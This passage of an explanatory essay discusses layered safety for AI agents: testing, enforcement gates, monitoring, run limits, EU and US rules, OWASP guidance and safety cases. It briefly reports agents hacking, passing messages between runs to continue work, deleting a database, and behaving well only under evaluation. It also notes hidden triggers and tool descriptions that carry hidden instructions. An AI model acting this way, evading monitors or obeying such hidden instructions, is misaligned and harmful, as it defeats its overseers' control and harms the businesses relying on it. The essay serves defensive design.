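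If nobody monitors the agent, the shop can limit the harm by capping the total number of requests the agent handles before someone checks the accounts. A daily cap would only slow the harm, because the agent starts again the next morning. Suppose the total cap is 500 requests. Under the earlier model, an agent with testing and the gate in place takes one harmful action per 5,000 requests, or 0.1 on average in a batch of 500. Even if both layers failed and the agent paid every customer an extra $40, the shop would lose $20,000 before the check.

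Limiting the length of each run helps with agents that work for hours. A two-hour limit would have interrupted the runs in Anthropic's hacking incidents. But OpenAI's agents left messages for one another, and an agent that can do that may continue where the last one stopped, so the shop would also need to clear whatever a run leaves behind. Podala Narasimha adds a circuit breaker, which hands the problem to a person after repeated failed repairs or refused calls, or when a change hasn't helped.

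OpenAI used substitutes of this kind on a large scale after the Hugging Face incident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused research work in which models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then opened a narrower, more secure route for running code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

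Temporary limits need an owner and an end date. Otherwise a busy team may lift them before the missing layer is ready, or get used to them and never build it.

### Which layer to build first

Security researchers often put enforcement first. *Ring-0 by Default* argues that operating systems treat a running program as possibly hostile, while agents treat the model as a cooperative component and act on its output with the user's full authority. Podala Narasimha wants every control to hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent. Under that approach, companies start with agents that can only read and propose, and allow them to do more as evidence accumulates.

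This argument is strongest for irreversible harm, because monitoring finds it too late. The weakness is that someone has to know which rule to write. Podala Narasimha also concedes that a policy can forbid known bad actions but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

Chu puts tests first in a proposed research programme because, without benchmarks for attacks that unfold over several sessions, researchers can't measure whether a defence against them works or calibrate a monitor to detect them. This argument about research priorities applies in a weaker form to the shop, whose gate and alarms may not work if nobody has tried them. Testing is also the only safe way to observe an irreversible mistake, though testing alone would probably miss one as rare as the database deletion.

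Chu also makes part of the case for starting with monitoring. Some agents may behave well in every test and go wrong only in unfamiliar situations, which Chu compares to a disloyal employee who passes every audit. Chu concludes that effort should shift from tests before release to continuous monitoring. The survey cites a simulation in which agents that learn from experience had drifted significantly after about 1,000 interactions, a figure Chu treats as a rough estimate. The refund agent would handle that many requests in three days, but it doesn't learn from its work.

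*Reality Is the Final Verifier* reaches a similar conclusion from software engineering, partly because people often discover what they want by watching a system work. For example, a manager may not realise that large refunds need approval until the agent has paid its first four-figure refund.

Chu's claim that no test could detect the disloyal agent is true by definition, because Chu defines the agent as one that behaves correctly under evaluation. Monitoring also misses a hidden trigger in the model until it fires, because there is nothing unusual to record before then. But where the harm is reversible, starting with monitoring makes sense. If the agent files a return under the wrong category, a nightly check can find the mistake with a short query, and staff can correct it in the morning and turn it into a new test.

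The best order therefore depends on whether the harm can be undone. For payments and deletions, the shop should build the gate first and then test it. It can start with monitoring for mistakes it can reverse. The shop can't take back a false promise in an email, and no simple rule will catch one, so testing and human approval should come first there. If the shop can delay an action's effect, monitoring can come earlier.

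Qi and colleagues argue that an agent needs protection at most or all stages at once, because a failure at one stage can spread to the others. That is a good standard for a finished system, but a small team still has to build one protection first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a compromise. During training, when the company is less sure how a model will behave, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

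### Laws and standards in December 2026

The EU AI Act has duties for all three layers, but they apply only to uses that the law classifies as high-risk.

| Layer | Main duties for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Testing | Article 9: test before release against measures set in advance |
| Enforcement | Article 14: let people intervene and stop the system; Article 15: resist attempts to manipulate it |
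| Monitoring | Article 12: record events automatically; Article 72: collect and analyse data on performance after release |

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

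Chu points out that the list of sensitive uses doesn't include agents as a category, so whether an agent is covered depends on what it is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants would be covered, but the refund agent probably would not. Chu also objects that Article 14 doesn't say which steps of a 30-step plan a person should oversee, or how oversight should increase when an action is irreversible. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models already have separate duties to test those models with hostile inputs and report serious incidents, but these duties don't apply to a shop that uses a model to pay refunds.

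State laws in the US also concentrate on the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its own account of its practices under the Californian and EU rules, covers the company's released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq.

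Guidance from NIST and OWASP, a software security non-profit, is voluntary. In its general framework for managing AI risk, NIST advises organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their risks. Chu criticises the framework for lacking agent-specific procedures and a way to measure attacks that build up over time.

OWASP gives more concrete guidance. In 2025 it published a list of threats to agents and ways to reduce them, and in December of that year a top ten of risks for applications built on agents. Podala Narasimha's ten threats broadly follow this work, and a team could use the list to fill in rows of its coverage table. OWASP also warns about tools whose descriptions change after a company has approved them, since an agent reads those descriptions and may follow instructions hidden in them. A gateway can store a digital fingerprint of each approved description and block the tool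 if the fingerprint changes.

### What a safety case adds

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses a similar definition and adds that evidence must support the argument.

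A safety case has to explain why the protections in the coverage table are enough. The shop might claim that wrong refunds will cost it less than $500 a month. It would support this with its test results, the rehearsal in which the gate held all 20 second payments, and an estimate of how often two layers fail together. It would also have to list its assumptions, including that each purchase has one order number. A colleague who handles exchanges could then point out that this is false before the agent refunds the same lamp twice.

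On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar for training its most capable models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

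The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal that covers all three layers. Under the proposal, developers should use versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandbox and find its gaps. They should track how often a model recognises a test, and set levels at which training may not proceed. A live monitor should be able to page a person and pause the run. Developers should store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

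Under the proposal, several senior managers would review the safety case and each could veto the run, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. That rule would not have helped with the 27 June alert, because staff responded and let the run continue. The veto also has a weakness, because the reviewers would all work for the same company and face the same pressure to keep up with competitors, so their mistakes could have a common cause.

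The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. By 18 November, however, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

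A company that writes its own safety case still decides how much evidence is enough. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for industry-wide limits that would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards.
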